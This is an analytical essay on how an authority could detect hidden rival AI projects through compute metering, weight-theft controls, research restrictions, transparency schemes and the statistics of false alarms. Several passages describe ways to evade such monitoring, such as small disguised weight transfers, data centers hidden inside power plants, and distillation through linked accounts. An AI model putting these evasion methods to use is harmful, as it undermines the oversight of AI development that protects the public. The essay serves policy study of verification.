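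The monopolist could prevent distillation of its own models by refusing to sell access to them, but everyone else would then lose most of the models' benefits. If it did sell access, its customer records might give it the best chance of noticing a rival.

### Stolen and published weights

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. That fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, and a connection of one gigabit per second can send it in a little over two hours.

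Owners can slow theft over the network by limiting outgoing data. Suppose a service answers 100 million questions a day at 2 kilobytes per answer, or 200 gigabytes in total. A thief who hid a stolen 1-terabyte file in an extra 1 percent of traffic would need 500 days to send it. To watch for this, owners only have to count the data leaving the building. Counting does not stop an employee from carrying out a drive, so guards also have to search people.

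Inspecting a sample of devices is less effective against model theft than against illegal training. Aarne and Petrie observe that secretly training a model would require tampering with many chips, but that stealing one might require only a single compromised device. They propose taking apart one in every 1,000 finished devices for detailed tests. This would give inspectors a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised device if an attacker had slipped in 1,000, but only a 0.1 percent chance if there were just one.

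After a theft, the authority has to search for computers running the model, which may be a much smaller target than the ones that trained it. Current law offers little help in stopping copies at the border. An American rule of January 2025 created an export category for the weights of certain AI models, but in May 2025 the government announced it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, a November 2026 rule formally removed the category.

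Some developers publish their weights on purpose. The authority will easily notice such a release, but by then anyone may have downloaded the file, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, can run on a single H100. Anyone with a copy of a published model can also train it further. About 100 H100s, in a building that looks like any other commercial site, can reach MIRI's limit for such post-training in a month. To stop a dangerous release, a monopolist would therefore have to find the developer while the model was still in training.

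### Training data

Moving training data is even easier than renting chips. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At roughly four bytes each, they take up 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Much of this kind of data comes from public websites, and smaller AI projects use similar collections. To track it, an authority would have to monitor bulk downloads, dataset sales and the contents of private storage worldwide.

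Checks are more practical inside a declared site. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a dataset's statistical properties with those of ordinary text, asking the owner to show where a random sample came from, or using an AI model to search for forbidden material such as biological sequences. A cheater could plant coded messages in a public dataset beforehand, or have a supplier do it. AI-generated data is even harder to trace, because inspectors have to check the program that produced it.

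Most proposals therefore leave data out of their counts and deal with it through controls on research. Choosing what a model learns from is a large part of AI research. Dean and Larsen put generating and filtering data in the same category as experiments on algorithms, and a list of approved training techniques could cover both.

### What only private traffic would show

| Flow | Visible from meters, accounts or public sources | Visible only in the content |
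|---|---|---|
| Jobs at declared sites | Hours of use, and whether chips are training | Whether a licensed training run is the one the owner declared |
| Rented chips | Customer, payments, number of chips | What the customer is running |
| Distillation | Linked accounts and high volumes | Whether the questions are designed to copy the model |
| Stolen weights | Large outgoing transfers | Small transfers disguised as ordinary traffic |
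| Published weights | The release | Private copies and later changes to them |
| Training data | Some purchases and bulk downloads | What a dataset contains |

A simple rule takes less intrusion to enforce than a detailed one. If the authority forbids all large training runs outside its own project, meters and customer records could provide most of the information it needs at the sites it can enter. If it licenses some training, it has to examine code and data to tell legal runs from illegal ones. Sealed checks, once they are ready, could limit how much inspectors learn.

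Distillation is the hardest of these flows to detect without reading what people write, because the evidence is in the questions they send to the model. Reading the data does not always reveal stolen weights, since a thief can encrypt the file first. To help detect distillation, an authority could ban companies from promising not to store conversations. Hospitals and law firms that rely on such promises would then have their conversations stored too, because nobody can identify the distillers before checking the conversations.

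## Watching research and researchers

Even if chip registers, satellites and meters all work perfectly, someone could invent a training method that needs a tenth of the chips. Testing such an idea may take little hardware, and its inventor can email it to a rival project. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as compute. They are especially concerned about sudden jumps in efficiency, which would give an authority little time to lower its limits. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability 7.2-fold on its own. They also worry that someone could make an entirely different approach to AI work with far less compute.

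### How much hardware does an innovation need?

The main evidence comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, who also helped write the draft treaty. Barnett listed 36 innovations that went into the first stage of training two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For the paper that introduced each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the experiments and noted the combined speed of the chips.

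The table gives five examples. The last column shows how long 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities, would take to perform the same number of operations at 40 percent of peak speed.

| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP in the experiments | Hardware, in H100s | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.1 | 2 hours |
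| FlashAttention (2022) | Runs a central calculation faster | 6 × 10^20 | 2.6 | 27 hours |
| FP8-LM (2023) | Trains with 8-bit numbers | 1.1 × 10^23 | 16 | 6 months |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | unknown | 2 years |
| ZeRO (2019) | Spreads a large model's memory over many chips | negligible | 51 | needs more chips |

Of the 36 innovations, 24 used less than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft would start monitoring training runs. MIRI's team also says that about two-thirds needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. That figure is less reliable because Barnett could establish the hardware for only 23 innovations, 15 of which were at or below the 16-H100 limit. Ten of the 13 with unknown hardware used more than 10^22 FLOP, so they probably ran on larger clusters, and the true share may be lower than two-thirds.

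Nearly all of the eight innovations known to have needed more than 16 H100s are ways to fit large models onto hardware or divide the work among many chips. A hidden project with a small cluster could do without most of them, so a hardware limit would tend to block the research such a project needs least.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training (which has become a larger part of development), and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. These omissions make research appear to need less computing power than it does. But the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to economize, and under a limit on computing power they could have run smaller experiments or waited longer for results.

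Research is also taking more compute. Among innovations that took a measurable amount, the total grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and limits on compute might then slow research considerably. For now, a member of MIRI's team expects the treaty's chip controls to block only about a third of innovation.

### MIRI's restricted research

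MIRI's draft deals with the rest by making some research illegal. It restricts four kinds:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training across scattered sites or otherwise evading the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, would stay legal. An international office would sort restricted research into a "controlled" class, which governments would monitor, and a "banned" class. Nobody could fund, teach, publish or host banned research. Governments would set up secure channels for scientists who found a banned result by accident.

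A member of MIRI's team has acknowledged that the team does not yet have a good, specific definition of restricted research that officials could apply, or a settled way to verify the ban. FlashAttention, for example, would be hard to classify because it gives the same answers as the method it replaced, only faster, which helps a hospital training a small diagnostic model as much as a company training a frontier one. Officials would have to decide whether the speedup was large enough to ban. A monopolist could forbid all such work outside its own project, but it would still have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming and statistics.

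Scher and colleagues suggest that officials could check compliance by interviewing people who used to do restricted research or who work in neighboring fields, and by tracking where they are employed. Tracking employment has a precedent in the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so they would not sell their skills.

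The draft would also place auditors inside high-risk organizations. OpenAI, for example, might become a company that only builds products from existing models, while a few American and Chinese auditors made sure it was not developing better ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. An AI auditor would have a harder job, because a forbidden experiment can look like routine product testing, and a researcher can work out an idea at home.

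The last check is a list of approved techniques. Anyone training a model with more than 10^22 FLOP would give inspectors the code, and software could search it for methods not on the list. An unlisted method would be evidence that someone had done restricted research. Rivals would learn little from the list, because it would contain only well-known techniques, but it might change what scientists choose to study. Two-thirds of the inventions in Barnett's sample took less than 10^22 FLOP, so the check would miss most inventions at first, but it would stop researchers from testing or using them at scale on monitored chips. A hidden project with its own chips would avoid the check.

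### How many people would the authority have to watch?

Scher and colleagues argue that the ban is enforceable because few people have the necessary skills. Their counts of these people depend on how broadly the authority defines the group. The last column below assumes that everyone in a group has two interviews a year and that each interviewer conducts 400 a year.

| Group | People | Interviewers needed |
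|---|---|---|
| Critical researchers | perhaps 500 | 3 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | about 5,000 | 25 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | about 70,000 | 350 |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | about 1 million | 5,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | millions, possibly tens of millions | 5,000 per million |

Even interviewing all 70,000 conference attendees would take fewer staff than many tax offices have. Knowing whom to interview and whether they are telling the truth is harder.

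The figure of 500 comes from a member of MIRI's team, who guesses that without the top 500 researchers, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate. The draft treaty uses an older estimate than the sixfold one and assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, an authority has to cut its compute limit tenfold about every 25 months. If progress slowed to a third of that pace, the authority would have more than six years to make the same cut. That would be a large gain from watching so few people, but the team member calls their own numbers uncertain gut estimates.

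An authority that watched only the leading companies would miss some important researchers. Seven of the 36 innovations in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* came from universities, and the full set came from seven countries. A rival could also recruit capable people the authority had not thought to list.

A monopolist can hire the best researchers itself, an option that a treaty banning the research would not offer. Scher and colleagues cite the American program that took in German rocket engineers after the Second World War as a precedent for controlling experts by paying them well. But every person the monopolist hires learns its methods and could later take them to a rival.

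### Three attempts to keep science secret

Governments and scientists have tried before to keep dangerous research from spreading. In 1940, a committee of American physicists began asking journals to hold back papers on nuclear fission that might help Germany. In early 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to a discovery he had helped make. He found no response, and saw that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that April.

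Spies had already warned Moscow about British bomb research the year before Flyorov's letter. The journals' silence revealed that a project existed but hid its technical results. The *Physical Review* received one of the first papers on plutonium in January 1941 but did not publish it until 1946. Soviet spies inside the project obtained much of what the journals had withheld.

An authority could copy Flyorov and look for AI researchers who suddenly stop publishing. But leading companies already keep many of their methods secret, so researchers often stop publishing because they have taken a job at one. A ban on publishing would weaken this signal further, because law-abiding researchers would stop too.

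After the war, the United States made secrecy the default. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept all data on making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or generating nuclear power secret unless a government commission released it. This became known as "born secret", because the law covered an idea from the moment someone had it, even if that person was a private citizen with no access to government files. Companies could not build a civilian nuclear industry until a 1954 law let them see some of the data. The 1946 law also cut off Britain, which had helped develop the bomb, but Britain built its own by 1952. The Soviet Union had tested one in 1949, helped by designs that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on from Los Alamos before the law existed.

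The born-secret doctrine met its main test in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. The government saw a copy beforehand and persuaded a judge to block publication. By suing, it signaled that Morland had got something right. That September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with similar information by another amateur, Charles Hansen, and the government dropped the case. The article appeared in November, about seven months late. Scher and colleagues note that the courts never settled whether the doctrine violates freedom of speech.

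Cryptography, the science of codes, was harder to contain because testing an idea took only mathematics and an ordinary computer. In the late 1970s, American academics published methods that let strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, wanted to see such papers before they appeared. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after protests. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended, as a compromise, that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA, which could request changes but not order them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

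The NSA saw the papers that researchers chose to send, but the central ideas were already public. British government mathematicians had secretly discovered the same methods by the mid-1970s. They kept the secret until 1997, but Britain gained only a few years' lead because outsiders found the methods independently. American arms-export rules did more damage; according to Scher and colleagues, they held back private development and use of cryptography until 1996. The US government has also issued hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography patents over the decades, which can forbid inventors even to use their own inventions.

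AI research depends on scarce materials less than nuclear weapons work does, but more than cryptography does. Physicists who learned a nuclear secret still needed uranium or plutonium, which governments could guard, while cryptographers needed nothing scarce. An AI researcher can test many ideas on a few chips but needs thousands of chips to build a frontier model that uses those ideas. If the authority fails to contain an idea, it can still try to control the chips.

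### Total research transparency

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to MIRI's ban. Under what the AI Futures Project calls "total research transparency", anyone could see almost everything an AI researcher sees, including training code, model designs and experimental results. Anyone could also pay to run experiments on the latest models. The weights would stay secret, even from the researchers, and so would customers' data.

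Companies would do their research in data centers that American and Chinese monitors watched, and a public record would show everything that left the building. To protect model weights, the scheme would limit outgoing data to about a megabyte per second. At that rate, a thief who had the whole connection could still take a one-terabyte model in under 12 days, so protection would also depend on outsiders noticing something odd in the public record.

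Openness would make cheating risky, because a cheat could not predict which records outsiders would examine or how. It would also reduce the incentive to race, since competitors would see every new method immediately. Critics reply that being first would still have value, and that a published technique might make older models with downloadable weights dangerously capable.

Ajeya Cotra argues for transparency on the blog Planned Obsolescence, drawing on experience at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the nonprofit examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR staff sent the companies questionnaires, and every question needed an obvious connection to the risk that a model might act against its developers' wishes. Staff could not simply ask a company to describe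 its training process in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without having the blueprints.

Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they had shared. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the material. One employee who tested a company's defenses had to hide how the work was going from his manager for three weeks. When more people saw the findings, they raised considerations the small group had missed. Cotra argues that with full transparency, outside scientists would not have to guess in advance which facts would matter. Rules could also be looser, because informed outsiders, including competitors, could point out when a company was violating the spirit of the rules.

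Cotra concedes that this would require governments to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Cotra thinks a more limited system of outside audits is more likely, and METR is trying to develop one.

METR's work in November 2026 shows what an audit can add to a company's public statements. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR had access to private data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already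 crossed the company's early warning threshold. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public therefore could not check METR's conclusion.

Transparency would also help hidden projects. Plan A includes a guess that about 67 percent of progress in algorithms would leak to them. If researchers worked inside a secure site that released only model weights and redacted reports, 47 percent might still leak, partly because people remember what they have seen. The figure falls to 14 percent if the researchers could neither leave nor communicate with anyone outside. Plan A describes these figures as very rough guesses by people who are not security experts. It accepts the leaks because its designers fear bad regulation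 more than covert projects, and it would slow the search for new algorithms so that there was less to leak.

A monopolist could not publish its own methods without helping its rivals, so it would want to keep its project mostly sealed, with its best researchers confined to the site. It could still order everyone else to publish. Outside researchers would then be giving their discoveries to an organization that shared none of its own, and those with the best ideas would have good reason to keep quiet.

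### When AI does the research

Counting researchers works only while people do most of the research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small METR team had spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analyzed the tests. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the gain on messier work could differ.

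OpenAI has estimated how often its AI agents complete research tasks without human help. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October they completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded in 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

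By late summer, OpenAI's research agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In June, they had still been doing less than the humans. At the late-summer ratio, about 120 people and their agents put in as many workdays as 500 people without agents. An agent's workday is probably worth less than a good researcher's, but an authority that judged a project's size by its staff would still underestimate it.

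In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stated that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Watching the few people with the best judgment could therefore still slow a rival. The effect would shrink as agents improved, and a group of unknown programmers could make up for some of its inexperience by running more agents.

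This is a serious problem for MIRI's draft, which would let people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running those models could advance superintelligence much. The findings at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest this has changed. A current sensor might correctly show that a chip was being used only to answer questions, even though the answers were designs for a better training method.

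Plan A is better suited to monitoring research by agents at known sites. Any AI used for AI research would have to run inside the monitored data centers, which would keep records of its prompts and reasoning. Outsiders could use their own AI to search those records. The published methods would give agents hidden elsewhere a better starting point.

To find agents doing forbidden research, someone would have to look at what they were working on. Many AI companies already check whether customers are trying to make biological weapons, and they could check for restricted AI research the same way. Those checks cover only models that customers use through the company. Someone who downloaded a model's weights could run research agents on 16 H100s, within the limit in MIRI's draft, and no company would have a record of the work.

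## Combining the evidence and deciding whether a rival exists

An authority with chip records, satellite images and informants' reports still has to decide whether they add up to a rival project, and it has to decide in time. The condition for success is:

time to detect + time to respond < time the hidden project needs to become dangerous

Responding to a suspected rival includes confirming that it exists, agreeing on what to do, and doing it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for warning signs that are early and reliable. A warning is early if it comes before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, and reliable if a violation is very likely to set it off.

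Suppose a hidden project has 10,000 H100s and needs 10^26 operations, which takes nine and a half months. If the response takes three months, the authority has six and a half months to notice the project. But Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a project that began a year later could get the same result in about seven weeks, so the response would come too late even if the authority noticed on the first day. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft treaty has this problem. They believed in November 2025 that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI would weaken it.

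The authority can gain time by noticing the preparations, since a rival has to obtain chips and a building before training starts. A monopolist's lead also helps if the danger is that a rival will overtake it:

time to catch up = lead ÷ (rival's pace − monopolist's pace)

If a rival starts two years behind at the monopolist's normal pace of progress and moves 1.5 times as fast, it needs four years to catch up. If the monopolist pauses, the same rival needs only 16 months. A lead gives no extra time against dangers such as biological weapons.

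Waiting for announcements would use up much of a lead. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* includes a guess that the public typically hears of a frontier ability three to nine months after it first exists, and that delay is for companies everyone knows about.

Some rivals may not hide. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, borrow three terms from the political scientist Vipin Narang for how states pursue a bomb. A state can hedge by building up civilian technology it could later use for weapons, hide a weapons program, or sprint for the bomb in the open. A government with large legal data centers could hedge for years and then sprint. The authority would know about the sprint almost immediately, and stopping it would depend entirely on how fast the authority could respond.

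### Why most alarms would be false

Pilz and Heim's upper estimate for the number of data centers above 0.1 megawatts was 30,000. If five of them each housed a rival project, a test that caught 90 percent of hidden projects and wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent sites would flag four or five of the rivals and about 300 of the other 29,995 sites. Only about 1.5 percent of its flags would be right.

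A second test of the same quality helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. The table shows the average results.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Hidden projects flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test is positive | 4.5 | 300 | 1.5% |
| Two tests are both positive | 4.05 | 3 | 57% |
| Three tests are all positive | 3.6 | 0.03 | 99% |
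| Either of two tests is positive | 4.95 | 597 | 0.8% |

The same result comes from multiplying odds:

odds after a positive test = odds before × (share of hidden projects caught ÷ share of innocent sites flagged)

The odds start at about 1 to 6,000, and each positive test multiplies them by 90. One positive test raises them to 90 to 6,000, and a second raises them to 1.35 to 1, a probability of 57 percent.

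Requiring tests to agree lets more hidden projects escape, about one in five with two tests and more than one in four with three. A monopolist that cannot tolerate a single rival would want to follow up any positive result, which means investigating about 600 innocent sites. All these rates are hypothetical.

### Evidence that fails together

Real tests are rarely independent, because the same innocent activity often triggers more than one. Suppose the first test looks for steady electricity use and the second for steady heat. Of the 300 innocent sites that the first test flags, 60 are bitcoin mines, and the second test flags all of those plus 1 percent of the other 240. That leaves about 62 false alarms instead of the three expected from independent tests, and the chance that a double alarm is correct falls from 57 percent to about 6 percent.

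Tests can also miss the same site for the same reason. Wasil and colleagues list ways to evade each method they examine, and one way to hide a data center's electricity use is to put the data center inside a power plant. The plant's heat would probably mask the computers' heat as well, so tests for electricity use and for heat would both miss the site.

Wasil and colleagues hope to combine imperfect methods so that the strengths of one cover the weaknesses of another. This works only if the methods measure different things. Allison and Herzog describe, for example, how scientists who monitor nuclear tests combine measurements of ground vibrations, sound in air and water, and radioactive particles. An earthquake can shake the ground much as a bomb does, but it does not release the radioactive products of a nuclear explosion.

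The equivalent for AI would be to combine physical signs with paperwork and information from people. In *Covert Compute*, an investigation for the nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to trace three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. The investigation covered university purchases, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the owners behind a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. Different organizations keep these records for different purposes, so a smuggler would struggle to falsify them all consistently. But the importer was already under American scrutiny, so in its case the records added detail to an existing suspicion.

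Refusing an inspection can also count as evidence, but mainly under a treaty. If nearly every honest member lets inspectors in, a refusal considerably raises the odds that the member has broken the treaty. A monopolist's rivals would refuse whether or not they had anything to hide, so their refusals would be weak evidence.

### How long could a project stay hidden?

If the authority has the same chance p of discovering a project each year, the project's chance of staying undiscovered for t years is (1 − p)^t. If p is 30 percent, the project has about a one-in-three chance of staying undiscovered for three years (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34).

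| Yearly chance of discovery | Chance of lasting 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |

These odds are for a single project, but a monopolist has to find every rival. If there were five projects, each with an independent 30 percent chance of discovery per year, the chance that at least one would go undiscovered for three years would be 88 percent.

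The chance of discovery will probably change over time. Construction is the most visible stage, so a project that survives it may become harder to find. Growth may make it easier to find, because a larger project needs more people and power. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists common reasons for doubting that a company could secretly automate AI research: the workforce would be large enough for someone to talk, foreign spies would probably find out, and the energy use would be hard to hide. A company might also need many customers to train a powerful model. Research agents weaken the first reason because they reduce the staff needed, leaving fewer potential informants.

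The authority also has to interpret years in which it finds nothing. Suppose one analyst starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a rival exists, another starts at 5 percent, and both agree that the search finds 30 percent of hidden projects a year. After three empty years, the first should still put the chance at about 26 percent and the second at about 2 percent. They disagree only because they started with different beliefs, and satellite images can't settle which starting belief was right. If the search finds a smaller share of hidden projects than they assumed, the empty years should lower both estimates by less.

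### How investigators found earlier secret programs

Secret weapons programs are the closest precedent. The dates in the table are approximate, particularly the starting dates.

| Program | Start | Exposure | Years hidden | How outsiders found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1981 | 1991 | 10 | Inspections after a lost war, with help from a defector |
| Iran's Natanz enrichment plant | 2000 | 2002 | 2 | An exiled opposition group announced it |
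| Syria's Al Kibar reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside |
| The Soviet Biopreparat organization | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | A senior scientist defected to Britain |

Routine inspections exposed none of the four. In Iraq, international inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear center while secret work went on in other buildings there. The Syrians built a plain outer shell around their reactor to hide its shape and piped in water from the Euphrates so that the reactor needed no cooling tower. American analysts had noticed the building from above but had not established what it was.

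The Soviet organization Biopreparat developed biological weapons behind a civilian front and employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments got a major clue in 1979, when anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. The defector Vladimir Pasechnik could describe the program's inner workings, which outside evidence had not revealed.

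The four programs stayed hidden for an average of eight and a half years, which corresponds to a discovery rate of about 12 percent a year. At that rate, a project has a 68 percent chance of staying hidden for three years, twice the figure in the earlier example. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, and the list omits programs that nobody discovered, so the true rate could be lower. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before its president publicly confirmed the program in 1993, though foreign governments had suspected it for years. The list also omits plans that spies or inspectors stopped early, and including them would raise the rate.

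An AI project might be easier to find than a biological laboratory, because it needs a lot of electricity, but it could finish much sooner than a nuclear program. Even Natanz, the quickest discovery on the list, took longer to find than 10,000 H100s would take to perform 10^26 operations.

Allison and Herzog observe that detection tends to improve in jumps after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's program led to the Additional Protocol, which gives nuclear inspectors broader access in countries that accept it. Revelations about the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network prompted governments to combine trade, shipping and network data. Allison and Herzog model the contest as a score for concealment minus a score for detection. They start concealment at 20 and detection at 50, illustrative numbers that give detectors a comfortable advantage, then let concealment improve continuously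 while detection improves in steps. Concealment can therefore catch up between steps. Waiting for failures to improve detection would be a poor strategy for an authority that believed the first undetected rival could be catastrophic.

### The nuclear inspectors' targets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, has quantified the timing condition. Its *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

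The agency also sets a goal for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion of that much material, based on how long a state would need to turn it into bomb parts.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

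The goals do not fully meet the timing condition. A state that diverted plutonium metal could have bomb parts weeks before the agency's deadline for detecting the diversion. Inspectors accept this partly because continuous monitoring would be expensive and intrusive. According to the glossary, the agency usually sets the chance of a false alarm in a statistical test at 5 percent or less. That is workable for an agency that can visit a plant and recount its material, but a 5 percent rate across 30,000 data centers would produce 1,500 false alarms.

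An AI authority could set similar goals, measured in chips instead of kilograms. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would take 29 days to exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations, and a cluster of 10,000 would take three. Three days would be too short to search satellite images and then make a diplomatic request, so the authority would have to notice missing chips before anyone switched them on, or already have a monitor at the site.

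The IAEA's figures apply to material at places a government has declared. Iraq's secret program was outside that system, and the agency has no comparable deadline for finding a plant that nobody has told it about.

### Three inspections or seven

Someone also has to decide how much remaining doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground test from a natural tremor, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet Union proposed three visits a year and the United States wanted seven, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026).

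Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not figures from technical experts. The Soviets also had reason to fear that inspectors would spy. If 100 tremors a year had been ambiguous and inspectors had chosen among them at random, three visits would have given them a 3 percent chance of reaching a particular secret test, and seven would have given them a 7 percent chance. Better targeting would have raised both chances, but some doubt would have remained either way. The two sides also disagreed on other issues, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

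Daley expects AI monitoring to make the problem worse. More access gives more assurance but exposes more secrets. Limiting access leaves doubt, which opponents of an agreement can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis would help inspectors detect violations, but would also let them infer more about everything else they see. Daley therefore suggests that the United States and China agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. Such a bargain is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, because a government that expected this would have no reason to warn its rival.

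A monopolist would not have to negotiate the number of inspections, but it would still have to choose what probability of a hidden rival to accept. It could accept a 2 percent chance and later, under new leaders, decide that the same chance was intolerable.

### Plan A's covert project

Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, points out that nobody has publicly worked through a competing proposal as a scenario in nearly as much depth. In one branch of the scenario, China starts a covert project after agreeing to a deal with the United States in 2029. The planners assume the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of that year, around half of which are used for AI research.

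To win, the covert project would have to stay undetected and progress fast enough. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10 percent and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile. The discovery calculation shows roughly what that estimate requires. If the covert project needed ten years, a yearly discovery chance of 21 percent would be enough by itself to bring its odds below 10 percent. At the 12 percent suggested by the four weapons programs, it would have a 28 percent chance of staying hidden for ten years, so its odds would fall below 10 percent only if it was also likely to progress too slowly.

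The covert project may not be this slow. One reader asked why it would need more than ten years to do one year's work, since the pause in the scenario begins about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. The planners replied that compute drives progress and the project has very little of it. Legal AI research has about 200 times as many chips, so if progress were proportional to compute, that year's work would take the project about 200 years. The planners presumably reached their much shorter estimate by allowing for algorithms the project could copy and for diminishing returns to compute. The estimate also depends on how many chips the project has. If 1.5 percent of 200 million chips went untraced and ended up in one place, the project would have 3 million, six times the number assumed in the branch.

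The planners also expect detection to improve. By 2040 in the scenario, they are very confident that no covert project exists, partly because of lie detectors and better ways to check computations without revealing them, neither of which is ready now.

Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, argued that a covert project could be worthwhile even if it did not win. China might count it as a gain if the deal slowed the United States, and a secret project would add to that gain with little extra downside. The 10 percent figure does not account for this because it covers only the chance of victory.

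Plan A relies largely on its legal, transparent projects for protection against covert ones. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Kokotajlo's interview, a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with them. A monopolist would have the same protection only while it kept developing AI.

### Acting on a wrong answer

A standard rule from decision theory gives the level of certainty at which it makes sense to act:

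act if the probability of a rival > cost of a false accusation ÷ (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed rival)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the authority should act when the probability is above 50 percent. The double alarm in the earlier example, at 57 percent, would just pass. If the authority thinks missing a rival is 100 times as bad as attacking an innocent site, the required probability falls to about 1 percent. Even a flag from a single test, which is right 1.5 percent of the time, would then justify an attack. The authority would bomb about 300 innocent data centers to destroy four or five hidden projects.

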